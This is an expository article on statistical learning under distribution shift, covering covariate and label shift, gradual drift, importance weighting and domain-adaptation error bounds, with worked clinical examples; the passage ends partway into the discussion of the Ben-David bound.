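# Learning when the data distribution changes: what is gained by assuming a stable conditional distribution, and what by assuming gradual change

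## Why does a changing data distribution defeat ordinary learning guarantees?

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives inputs paired with labels and produces a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. For example, a hospital might train such a rule on last year's X-rays and diagnoses. The theory assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, but often they do not. This is called distribution shift or dataset shift. The labelled training data come from one distribution, the *source*, and the rule must do well on another, the *target*. Without some assumption relating the two, success on the source is no evidence of success on the target. Researchers have relied mainly on two such assumptions: conditional invariance, which means that some named conditional probability is the same in source and target while the rest of the distribution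 changes, and gradual change, which means that distributions close in time differ only a little.

### The guarantee for one fixed distribution

A learning problem has an input X, a label Y and a joint distribution P(X,Y) over the two. A predictor h predicts the label from the input, and a loss function scores the prediction. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of h under P, written R_P(h), is its expected loss, which in this case is the probability of a mistake. We cannot compute the risk because P is unknown, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the n training examples. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a fixed class.

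Whether a low empirical risk implies a low risk depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is, since a class that can fit anything will also fit noise. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) into two groups in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class with few parameters can still have a high VC dimension. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) mentions a class of sine curves with a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

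The same survey states the classical bound. If the n examples are independent draws from P, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

R_P(h) ≤ (empirical risk of h) + √( (4/n) · ( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

For straight lines in the plane and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.12 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with 100,000. Sharper analysis, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits to Michel Talagrand's work of 1994, removes the logarithm of n. The *excess risk* of empirical risk minimisation, the gap between its risk and that of the best predictor in the class, then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) found that empirical risk minimisation still falls short of the optimum by a factor of √ln(1/τ) when the best predictor has a small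 error rate τ. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) nearly completes the theory for a single fixed distribution by constructing a learner that matches the known lower bounds, up to constants, at every error rate of the best predictor.

All of it concerns R_P, the risk under the distribution that produced the sample. For a target Q one can write

R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + [ R_Q(h) − R_P(h) ],

and the classical bound controls only the first term. The bracket does not contain n. A million further source examples leave it exactly where it was.

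### Two targets that no data can tell apart

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses photographs of cats and dogs to show how large the bracket can get. Suppose the photographs stay the same but the labels swap, so that every former cat is now a dog and every former dog is now a cat. Someone who has only the new photographs cannot tell whether the labels have changed.

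The example contains a short proof that some assumption is unavoidable. Let the label be 0 or 1, and take two targets, Q₀ and Q₁, with the same distribution of inputs and opposite labels: at every input x, Q₁(Y=1|x) = 1 − Q₀(Y=1|x). A learner receives labelled examples from the source and as many unlabelled inputs as it likes from the target. These data have the same distribution whichever target is the real one, so the learner produces the same classifier h in both cases (or, if it randomises, picks h with the same probabilities). At each input, h is wrong under Q₁ exactly as often as it is right under Q₀. Therefore

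R_Q₀(h) + R_Q₁(h) = 1,

and h errs at least half the time on one of the two. Tossing a coin gives an error of one half on both, so in the worst case no learner beats a coin. The argument nowhere uses the size of the sample. If Q₀ happens to be the source itself, a classifier with an error of 5% there has an error of 95% on Q₁.

A complete reversal of labels is rare, but some milder changes can also defeat learning. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a case in which the learner must decide whether to predict from the horizontal or the vertical coordinate of each point. Only target labels can show which is right, so no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough. It is also impossible in general to estimate a classifier's target error from such data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*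 that, without restrictions on the classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine its target accuracy only if they also determine the target's P(Y|X). Estimating the error is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

The same reasoning applies to data that arrive over time. Suppose the learner has labelled examples from each of the distributions P₁, P₂, …, P_T at successive steps. If the next distribution can be anything, then two possible next distributions, with the same inputs but opposite labels, are both consistent with the same history. The learner's error is at least one half on one of them, no matter how long or steady the history was.

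### Which factor stays fixed

Conditional invariance rules out such reversals by fixing part of the joint distribution. There are two ways to split it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

Both equations hold for every distribution. We make an assumption only when we specify which factor the source and target share. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. A change in P(Y|X) is called *conditional shift*, or concept shift. For instance, the name for a soft drink varies by region in the United States.

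These assumptions are easy to confuse, but a medical example shows how they differ. A clinic's test is positive for 80% of people with a certain disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of people without it (its specificity). X is the test result, and Y is whether the person has the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, we would expect the following.

| | 10% of patients ill | 30% of patients ill |
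|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 80 | 240 |
| Ill, negative test | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, positive test | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy, negative test | 810 | 630 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Share of negatives who are ill | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The test works the same way in both columns, so P(X|Y) is constant and this is label shift. But P(disease|positive) rises from 0.47 to 0.77, and the best decision rule changes with it. At 10% prevalence, a patient who tests positive is still slightly more likely to be healthy, so the rule with the fewest errors is to declare everyone healthy. That rule is wrong in 10% of cases, against 11% for trusting the test. At 30% prevalence, declaring everyone healthy is wrong in 30% of cases, and trusting the test is wrong in 13%.

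Suppose a statistician has full records from the earlier period but only test results from the later one, in which the share of positives has risen from 17% to 31%. If she assumes covariate shift, she takes patients with a given test result to be as likely to be ill as before, and concludes that about 16% of patients are ill. If she assumes label shift, she concludes that 30% are ill, since no other prevalence would produce 31% positives. She estimates the test's error rate as 18% under the first assumption and 13% under the second, and her data fit both equally well. Garg and colleagues established the same conflict for inputs that follow a mixture of two bell curves. No method can therefore estimate the error correctly under both assumptions.

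The exception is when the input fully determines the label. In that case, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, P(Y|X) cannot change under label shift. With a perfect test, for example, everyone who tests positive is ill at any prevalence, and both conditionals stay the same. The choice between the two assumptions therefore matters most when the input leaves the label uncertain.

### Reasons to expect one conditional to be stable

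Since the data do not choose between the assumptions, the choice has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed the direction of causation as a guide. Let C be a cause and E its effect. The conditional P(E|C) describes the mechanism that turns one into the other, and they assume that it carries no information about P(C): if the causes become more or less frequent, that is no reason for the mechanism to change. The reverse conditional has no such independence. By Bayes' rule,

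P(C|E) = P(E|C) · P(C) / P(E),

so it contains P(C) and will generally move when P(C) does.

If X is the cause and Y the effect, the task is *causal* prediction, and P(Y|X) describes the mechanism. One example is predicting splicing patterns from genome sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the cellular machinery that does the splicing may have changed little in evolution, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. If Y is the cause and X the effect, the task is *anticausal*. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and a classifier that reads the digit infers the cause from the effect. P(X|Y) is then the better candidate for the stable distribution, and label shift is the natural assumption. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, note that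 in an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially even if the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

This argument rests on plausibility, and Schölkopf and colleagues say that their paper proves no theorems. Their setting has one cause, one effect and no hidden common causes. The lack of a reason for the mechanism to change also does not guarantee that it stays the same. For example, a new strain of a disease can bring new symptoms, and a new scanner can alter every image.

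The subject matter of a task doesn't always reveal whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, classifies tasks by how the data were produced. A task is causal if the inputs exist first and someone then derives labels from them, for example by annotation, and anticausal if the label comes first and gives rise to the input. Film reviews are anticausal data if the label is the writer's own opinion of the film, formed before writing the review. If paid readers later judge the sentiment of the same reviews, the labels depend on the text, and the data are causal.

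Sample selection can change a conditional distribution even when the underlying mechanism is stable. Suppose the clinic with 10% prevalence archives every positive test but only half of the negative ones. The archive then holds 80 ill patients with positive tests and 10 with negative tests, so the sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 80%. P(X|Y) has changed although the test has not. P(disease|positive) is still 80/170, because selection depended only on the test result. In general, selection on X alone preserves P(Y|X), and selection on Y alone preserves P(X|Y). Selection on both X and Y can change both conditional distributions. For example, if the archive omits half of the healthy patients with negative tests and keeps everyone else, the apparent specificity falls from 90% to 82%, and the share of negatives who are ill roughly doubles.

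Dive into Deep Learning reports a real case in which a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of that age. It therefore recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The recruitment had changed P(Y|X) as well as P(X), since practically every older man in the data was ill, which is far from true of the population. The textbook's description of the case as extreme covariate shift therefore seems too mild.

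A stable conditional distribution also requires that X contain every variable that matters. Suppose that an illness affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers at age 60, and that a model's inputs include patients' age but not whether they smoke. The risk for 60-year-olds is 11% in a population where 40% of them smoke, and 6.5% where 10% do. This difference is a conditional shift, although smoking does the same harm in both populations. If smoking were among the inputs, the same change would be covariate shift. A hidden variable that influences both X and Y causes a similar problem, and the direction of causation between X and Y then no longer determines which conditional is stable.

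Learning can fail even when the assumption of covariate shift is correct, because the source may have no data in some regions of the input space.

### Gradual change and two ways to measure it

The assumption of gradual change sets an upper bound Δ, the *drift rate*, on the distance between the distributions at consecutive steps: distance(P_t, P_{t+1}) ≤ Δ for every t. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give weather forecasting, finance and consumer preferences as examples of where data drift this way. Every part of the distribution can change, including both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), whereas conditional invariance holds one of these two fixed. But gradual change rules out the sudden jumps in P(X) that covariate shift allows, so neither assumption implies the other.

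What Δ means depends on the distance. The traditional choice is *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P,Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. (Many papers use the L₁ distance, which is twice as large, and Redko and colleagues include the factor of 2 in their definition of total variation.) A mistake by the classifier h is an event, so its probability differs between P and Q by at most TV(P,Q). In the clinic, the step from 10% to 30% prevalence has a total variation of 0.2, and the error rate of the rule that declares everyone healthy rises by exactly that much, from 10% to 30%. If the rise takes ten months at an even pace, Δ is 0.02 a month. Over k steps the distance can grow to kΔ, so a small Δ rules out a reversal of all labels in one step but permits one after 1/Δ steps.

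Total variation has two defects. It covers every event, including those irrelevant to every predictor under consideration. It also cannot, in general, be estimated from finite samples. Two samples from the same continuous distribution share no points, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 even though the true distance is 0.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced *discrepancy* as a remedy, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, adapted it to drift. It is the largest difference in risk between two distributions over all predictors in the class H:

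disc(P,Q) = max over h in H of |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)|.

For the loss that counts mistakes, discrepancy never exceeds total variation, because it depends only on the probabilities of the events "h makes a mistake" for h in H. It can be much smaller. For example, if the clinic's class contains only the rule that follows the test result and the rule that reverses it, the discrepancy between the two periods is 0.02, a tenth of the total variation.

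Mohri and Muñoz Medina construct an extreme case in which the total variation between P and Q can be close to 1 while the discrepancy for a class of predictors H is 0. P is uniform on a rectangle of width 2, centered on the vertical axis, that extends from −1 up to R. Q is uniform on its mirror image, which extends from 1 down to −R. The rectangles overlap only in a square around the origin, so the total variation is (R − 1)/(R + 1), which is 0.8 for R = 9 and approaches 1 as R grows. H consists of thresholds on the horizontal coordinate, and one of these thresholds determines the true labels. Any vertical strip has the same probability under P and Q, so every threshold has the same risk under both, which makes the discrepancy 0.

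The definition above requires labels from both distributions. Mansour and colleagues' version instead compares how often pairs of predictors in H disagree with each other, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs if H is not too complex. However, this version cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. It is exactly 0 for Q₀ and Q₁, the targets with opposite labels, because their inputs are identical. The labelled version is at least 0.9 for the same pair if H contains a classifier with an error of 5% on one of them. A low value from unlabelled data is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to believe that the labelling rule is stable.

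With discrepancy in hand, the guarantee for a fixed distribution extends to a changing one. Mohri and Muñoz Medina proved that for any sequence of distributions, with one independent example from each of the first T, every h in H satisfies with probability at least 1 − δ

R_{T+1}(h) ≤ (average training loss) + (a term of order √(d/T)) + (average of disc(P_t, P_{T+1}) over t = 1, …, T) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2T) ),

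where R_{T+1} is the risk under the next distribution. The discrepancy term is new. If all the distributions are equal, it vanishes and the classical guarantee returns. If the next distribution is arbitrary, it can be as large as 1, and the bound is empty. Under a drift rate of Δ it is at most (T + 1)Δ/2, which grows with the number of examples while the other error terms shrink. At Δ = 0.001 and T = 1,000 it has already reached 0.5.

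## What can be learned if the label still depends on the input in the same way?

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs differs between source and target. If the source also covers every kind of input found in the target, a learner can estimate a predictor's target risk without any target labels. The standard method is importance weighting, which weights each source example by how common its input is in the target relative to the source. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, developed it for cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the whole population. Weighting makes estimates more variable, sometimes too variable to be useful, and some models do better without it.

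### From source risk to target risk

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the inputs in source and target, and let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss. The target risk of a predictor h is

R_Q(h) = Σ_x q(x) Σ_y Q(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y),

with integrals in place of sums for continuous inputs. Without target labels Q(y|x) is unknown, but under covariate shift it equals P(y|x), which the source examples reflect. Substituting P(y|x) and then multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

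R_Q(h) = Σ_x p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · Σ_y P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = E_P[ w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y) ], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The target risk is therefore the average loss over the source distribution, with each example's loss multiplied by its *importance weight* w(x). For a fixed h, the weighted average loss on n source examples is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, and the learner can search for the h that minimises this estimate.

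The substitution assumes conditional invariance, meaning that P(Y|X) is the same in the source and the target. If P(Y|X) has changed, the formula gives the risk in a hypothetical population with the target's inputs, labeled as they would be in the source. The division assumes overlap, meaning that p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is. Without overlap, the formula omits the losses on target inputs that never occur in the source.

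Suppose 90% of source patients are young and 10% are old, while the target has equal numbers of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a young patient and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an old one. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of the young and 20% of the old has a source risk of 6.5%. Its weighted source risk is 0.9 · 0.56 · 5% + 0.1 · 5 · 20% = 12.5%, which equals its risk in the target.

### The price in variance

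Half of that estimate rests on a tenth of the data. The average weight under the source is always 1, so the usual measure of the damage is the second moment E_P[w²], which equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = n / E_P[w²].

In the example, E_P[w²] = 0.9 · 0.56² + 0.1 · 5² = 2.78, so 1,000 source examples count as 360 target examples. This figure is accurate for large samples if the classifier's error rate is the same for every input and the weighted sum of losses is divided by the sum of the weights. Otherwise it is only a guide. If the classifier errs on 20% of old patients and no young patients, the 1,000 examples count as about 210. If it errs on 20% of young patients and no old patients, they count as about 1,250, because the source has more young patients than a target sample of the same size would.

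The loss can be far larger with continuous inputs. Let the source be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target have the same variance but mean m. Then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and

E_P[w²] = exp(m²).

For m = 1, this is 2.7, about the same as for the young and old patients. For m = 3, it is about 8,100, so 10,000 examples are worth little more than one. Half of the target distribution then lies above 3, where only about one in 740 source examples falls.

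Small shifts in many inputs have the same effect, because the second moments of the weights for independent inputs multiply. If each of 100 independent inputs shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, each looks almost unchanged on its own, but E_P[w²] = exp(100 · 0.09) = exp(9), which is again about 8,100. In high dimensions, weighting on all inputs can therefore fail even when the weights are known exactly.

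Most of this reduction in effective sample size may be avoidable if the label depends on only a few of the inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shift in an irrelevant input changes the weights without changing how to predict. If the label depends on only one of the 100 inputs above, weights based on that input alone have a second moment of 1.09, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 914.

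### Error bounds for weighted learning

A learner that chooses among many predictors needs a bound that holds for all of them. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assume that the weights are known and at most M. For a finite class H and a loss between 0 and 1, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ (weighted training loss) + 2M(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(3n) + √( 2 E_P[w²] (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

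With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two error terms add up to 0.078 for the young and old patients, compared with 0.045 if there were no shift. The maximum weight M appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/n, so in large samples the second moment matters more. A better proof could not remove the dependence on the second moment. If H contains a predictor that is always wrong, and n is large enough relative to the weights, then with some fixed (though small) probability the estimate for some predictor in H is off by at least √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

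Requiring bounded weights is a severe restriction. The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this in his *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) with two normal distributions of equal variance whose means are 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost identical, yet the weights grow without limit as x increases. The very large weights belong to inputs that are rare in both distributions, and E_P[w²] is only 1.0025. To avoid the restriction, Cortes and colleagues proved a second bound that requires only a finite second moment of the weights. Its simplest form shrinks like n^(−3/8), up to logarithmic factors, instead of n^(−1/2).

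These guarantees no longer hold when the second moment is infinite. For normal distributions, this happens if the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios on both sides of this limit in a two-dimensional classification task, where the source and target were both mixtures of two normal distributions. Weighted learning succeeded at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples and varied widely between runs.

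An extreme case shows why. If both distributions have mean 0, but the target's standard deviation is 10 and the source's is 1, then the source example farthest from 0, out of n, has a weight that grows roughly like n^0.99. The weights sum to only about n on average, so a few examples can determine which predictor is chosen.

### Estimating the weights

In practice the densities are unknown, so the learner must estimate the weights from unlabelled source and target inputs. Estimating each density and taking the ratio tends to work poorly because density estimation is hard, as Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues note in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007). Small errors in the denominator also become large errors in the ratio. Direct methods estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

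One direct method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Pool equal numbers of both and let c(x) be the probability that an input x in the pool comes from the target. By Bayes' rule c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and therefore

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 patients from each population, the pool contains 900 + 500 young patients and 100 + 500 old ones. A young patient comes from the target with probability 500/1,400 and an old one with probability 500/600, which gives the weights 0.56 and 5 again. If the pool contains unequal numbers from the two populations, we multiply each weight by the ratio of source to target inputs. The classifier needs accurate probabilities, not just good guesses about where each input came from, because a change in c(x) from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

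Kernel mean matching weights the source examples without using a classifier. It chooses the weights so that, for a large collection of functions of the input, the weighted source averages match the target averages. If the only function indicates whether a patient is old, the weights must raise its average from 0.1 to 0.5. Since the weights must also average 1, they are again 0.56 for young patients and 5 for old ones. For richer inputs, a kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs, defines the collection of functions, and the method minimises the total mismatch over all of them.

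Both methods are difficult in high dimensions. As Shalizi's notes explain, the weight function is itself a probability density relative to the source, so estimating it is as hard as estimating a density. Jiao and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+p)), up to logarithms, where n is the amount of data, p is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the functions being estimated. For β = 2 and 100 inputs, halving the bound takes 2^52 times as much data. If five features contain everything relevant to the label and the learner has found them, halving it takes about 23 times as much.

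Unbounded ratios raise a further problem, since many estimators can only produce bounded functions. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, go around it by first comparing the target with a mixture of source and target:

φ(x) = q(x) / ( α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x) ).

This relative ratio never exceeds 1/α. For α = 1/2, a weight of 5 becomes 1.67 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 1.998. Their method estimates φ by a form of kernel mean matching, cuts off values too close to the limit, and converts the result back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). They proved that regression with these weights can converge at a nearly optimal rate if there is enough unlabelled data, and the amount needed grows as a power of the number of labelled examples. This improves on earlier theory, which assumed that the ratios were either bounded or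 known exactly. But the proof requires the weights to have a finite moment of order higher than 2, so it does not cover cases like the ratio of 0.3 above.

### Flattening and clipping

Since a few large weights cause most of the variance, shrinking them can be worth the bias it adds. *Flattening* replaces w with w^λ for an exponent λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). *Clipping* replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. The table shows the effect of both methods on a sample of 1,000 source patients and on the estimated error of the classifier that errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old, after we rescale the weights to average 1.

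| Method | Weight of young | Weight of old | Share of old after weighting | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 10% | 6.5% | 1,000 |
| Flattening, λ = 1/2 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 25% | 8.8% | 800 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 29% | 9.3% | 723 |
| Full weighting | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 12.5% | 360 |

Partial weighting in effect fits the model to a population between source and target. The resulting bias stays the same as the sample grows, but the variance shrinks, so the best compromise moves towards full weighting.

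Clipping is common, but it can remove the examples that matter. In the experiment of Cortes and colleagues with a ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error. Their alternative, which groups examples by weight and gives each one its group's average weight, converged faster than full weighting.

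The right degree of flattening depends on things the learner does not know, such as the noise level and how wrong the model is. Instead of choosing one exponent, *Handling Covariate Shift by Model Averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) fits a linear model for each of several exponents and averages the predictions, in proportions determined by the data. If the linear model is wrong, the error approaches that of the best possible average of these fits as the sample grows. If the linear model is right, a suitable penalty moves the average towards the unweighted fit. In simulations and one application to real data, the method often beat rules that select a single exponent.

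### When the model is right, weights only add noise

The unweighted fit can be the right goal, even though it minimises the training risk rather than the test risk, when the model is *well-specified*, meaning that it contains the true P(Y|X). Such a model has a predictor that is best at every input, so how often each input occurs doesn't affect which predictor is best.

The proof is short when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Minimising this loss on the training data is maximum likelihood estimation. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compares the true parameter θ* with any other θ at a fixed input x. The expected loss of θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two label distributions, which is never negative. The difference stays non-negative when averaged over any distribution of inputs, so θ* has the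 lowest risk under all of them.

When the model is *misspecified*, the best fit can depend on the input distribution. Suppose y = x² without noise, the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1. If the model is a straight line, the best fit to the source is y = x − 0.17, while the best fit to the target is y = 1.5x − 0.54. On the target, the source's line has a mean squared error of 1/180, sixteen times that of the best line there, and more source data will not reduce it. The importance weights are 2 in the upper half of the source range and 0 in the lower half, so weighting gives the best line for the target but discards half the sample. If the model includes an x² term, the unweighted fit already matches the curve, and weighting only discards half the data.

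Shimodaira established this contrast for large samples. The density ratio is the best weight function for a misspecified model, equal weights are best for a well-specified one, and samples of moderate size call for something in between. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the well-specified case to finite samples and to all possible algorithms. Under regularity conditions and with enough data, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of order

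Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor, where Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). I_S measures how precisely the source inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters costs on the target. They also proved that no algorithm without target labels can improve on this order in the worst case.

The density ratio does not appear in this expression and may be unbounded. For linear regression with one input, no intercept, and the two normal distributions whose means differ by 3, the trace is 10, compared with 1 without a shift. The shift therefore multiplies the error bound by 10, a much smaller factor than the density ratio's second moment of 8,100. In this example, the standard large-sample formula gives weighted least squares about 3,000 times the excess risk of the unweighted fit. A straight line estimated from inputs near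 0 can be extended to 3 with a moderate loss of precision, provided that the relationship is still straight there.

A simpler guarantee covers learning problems in which some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. If no weight exceeds M, then R_Q(h) ≤ M · R_P(h), since no region of the input space is more than M times as common in the target as in the source. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this to show that a class that can be learned efficiently without a shift can still be learned efficiently with one. For the young and old patients M is 5, so a learner can keep its error on the target to at most 5% by collecting enough source data to reach 1% error on the source.

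Covariate shift can amplify the error of a slightly misspecified model. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) considers a class containing a predictor whose error is at most ε at every input, so its mean squared error is at most ε² on any target. But even with unlimited data, unweighted least squares can select a predictor whose mean squared error on the target is almost Mε².

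Suppose ε = 0.05 and M = 100. One predictor is off by 0.05 everywhere. A second is perfect on 99% of the source and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Least squares picks the second because its squared error on the source is slightly lower. If the target consists entirely of that 1%, the second predictor's squared error there is about 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for the first.

Weighting would prevent this if the target were known in advance. Amortila and colleagues also propose a method that needs no information about the target. It compares each pair of predictors only at inputs where their predictions differ substantially, so many tiny advantages cannot offset one large error. With unlimited data, its target error is of order ε², without the factor M.

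For flexible models, whether unweighted fitting is optimal can depend on the density ratio. Ge and colleagues cite results on kernel regression that assume the true function lies in the model's function class. Under that assumption, unweighted fitting is optimal if the ratio is bounded. If the ratio has only a finite second moment, unweighted fitting can be suboptimal, but fitting with truncated weights is optimal.

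### Weighting in neural networks

Importance weights make some training mistakes count more than others, but modern neural networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, which leaves no mistakes to trade off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested whether weights still influence such networks by training image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights shifted predictions towards the favoured class, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between weights and predictions. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases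 behaved similarly.

Theory for linear classifiers suggests the reason. Consider an example at distance γ from the decision boundary, on the correct side, and let s be the length of the parameter vector. The usual training loss for this example is approximately e^(−sγ) once it is small. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w · e^(−sγ) = e^(−s(γ − ln(w)/s)).

The weight thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/s. When a classifier separates the data, training keeps lowering the loss by increasing s, so this displacement shrinks toward zero. For w = 256, it is 0.55 at s = 10 and 0.0055 at s = 1,000. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the examples lie. Byrd and Lipton used class weights, but the same calculation applies to weights that depend on the input.

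The argument also helps to explain why an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect in the experiments: the penalty keeps s finite. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not determine. Dropout, which disables random units during training, did not restore it. None of these remedies is a satisfactory correction for covariate shift, because the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of an unrelated penalty.

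Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Importance Weighting for Deep Learning*, later formally explained the fading effect in terms of gradient descent and margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after finitely many steps, the weights can still affect the error bound through the margin and the balance between source and target.

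Large networks may still need importance weights. Ge and colleagues suggest that such networks are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, but their theorem requires the data to determine the parameters, which is not the case when many settings fit the training set perfectly. Being approximately well-specified may also not be enough, because a small misspecification can be greatly amplified, as in the example of Amortila and colleagues. A perfect fit to the source examples does not show that a network has found the right P(Y|X) where the source is sparse.

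Recent work computes the weights from features learned by a neural network instead of from the raw inputs. The method of Jiao and colleagues first learns a small set of features from labelled source data, then trains a classifier on these features to tell source from target, and finally fits a weighted predictor on them. On six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average target accuracy of four variants that differed in whether they used the learned features and the weights. This is evidence that weights can still help when combined with neural networks, though the comparison is mainly with reduced versions of the same method.

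The approach also assumes more than covariate shift in the raw inputs. If the learned features omit something relevant to the label, this can cause a conditional shift, as the missing data on smoking did, and weighting cannot correct it.

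## Why can learning fail even if the label rule has not changed?

Under covariate shift, the source and target share a label rule, but the learner sees it only at the source's inputs. Where the source has no data, the labels could be anything. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers two further conditions: that the classifiers in a given class cannot easily distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions. The paper proves that adding only one of these conditions to covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning. If both hold, learning succeeds with or without covariate shift. Other guarantees require the source and target inputs to overlap, and often also assume that similar inputs tend to have the same label.

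### A bound on the target error

Without overlap, importance weighting cannot estimate the target risk, but it is still possible to bound it. The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For two classes and the loss that counts mistakes, every classifier h in the class H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D(P,Q) + λ, where

D(P,Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|,

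λ = min over h in H of [ R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ].

The source error R_P(h) can be estimated from labelled source examples. The divergence D(P,Q) measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. For this loss, it is the version of discrepancy that Mansour and colleagues defined for unlabelled inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H achieves.

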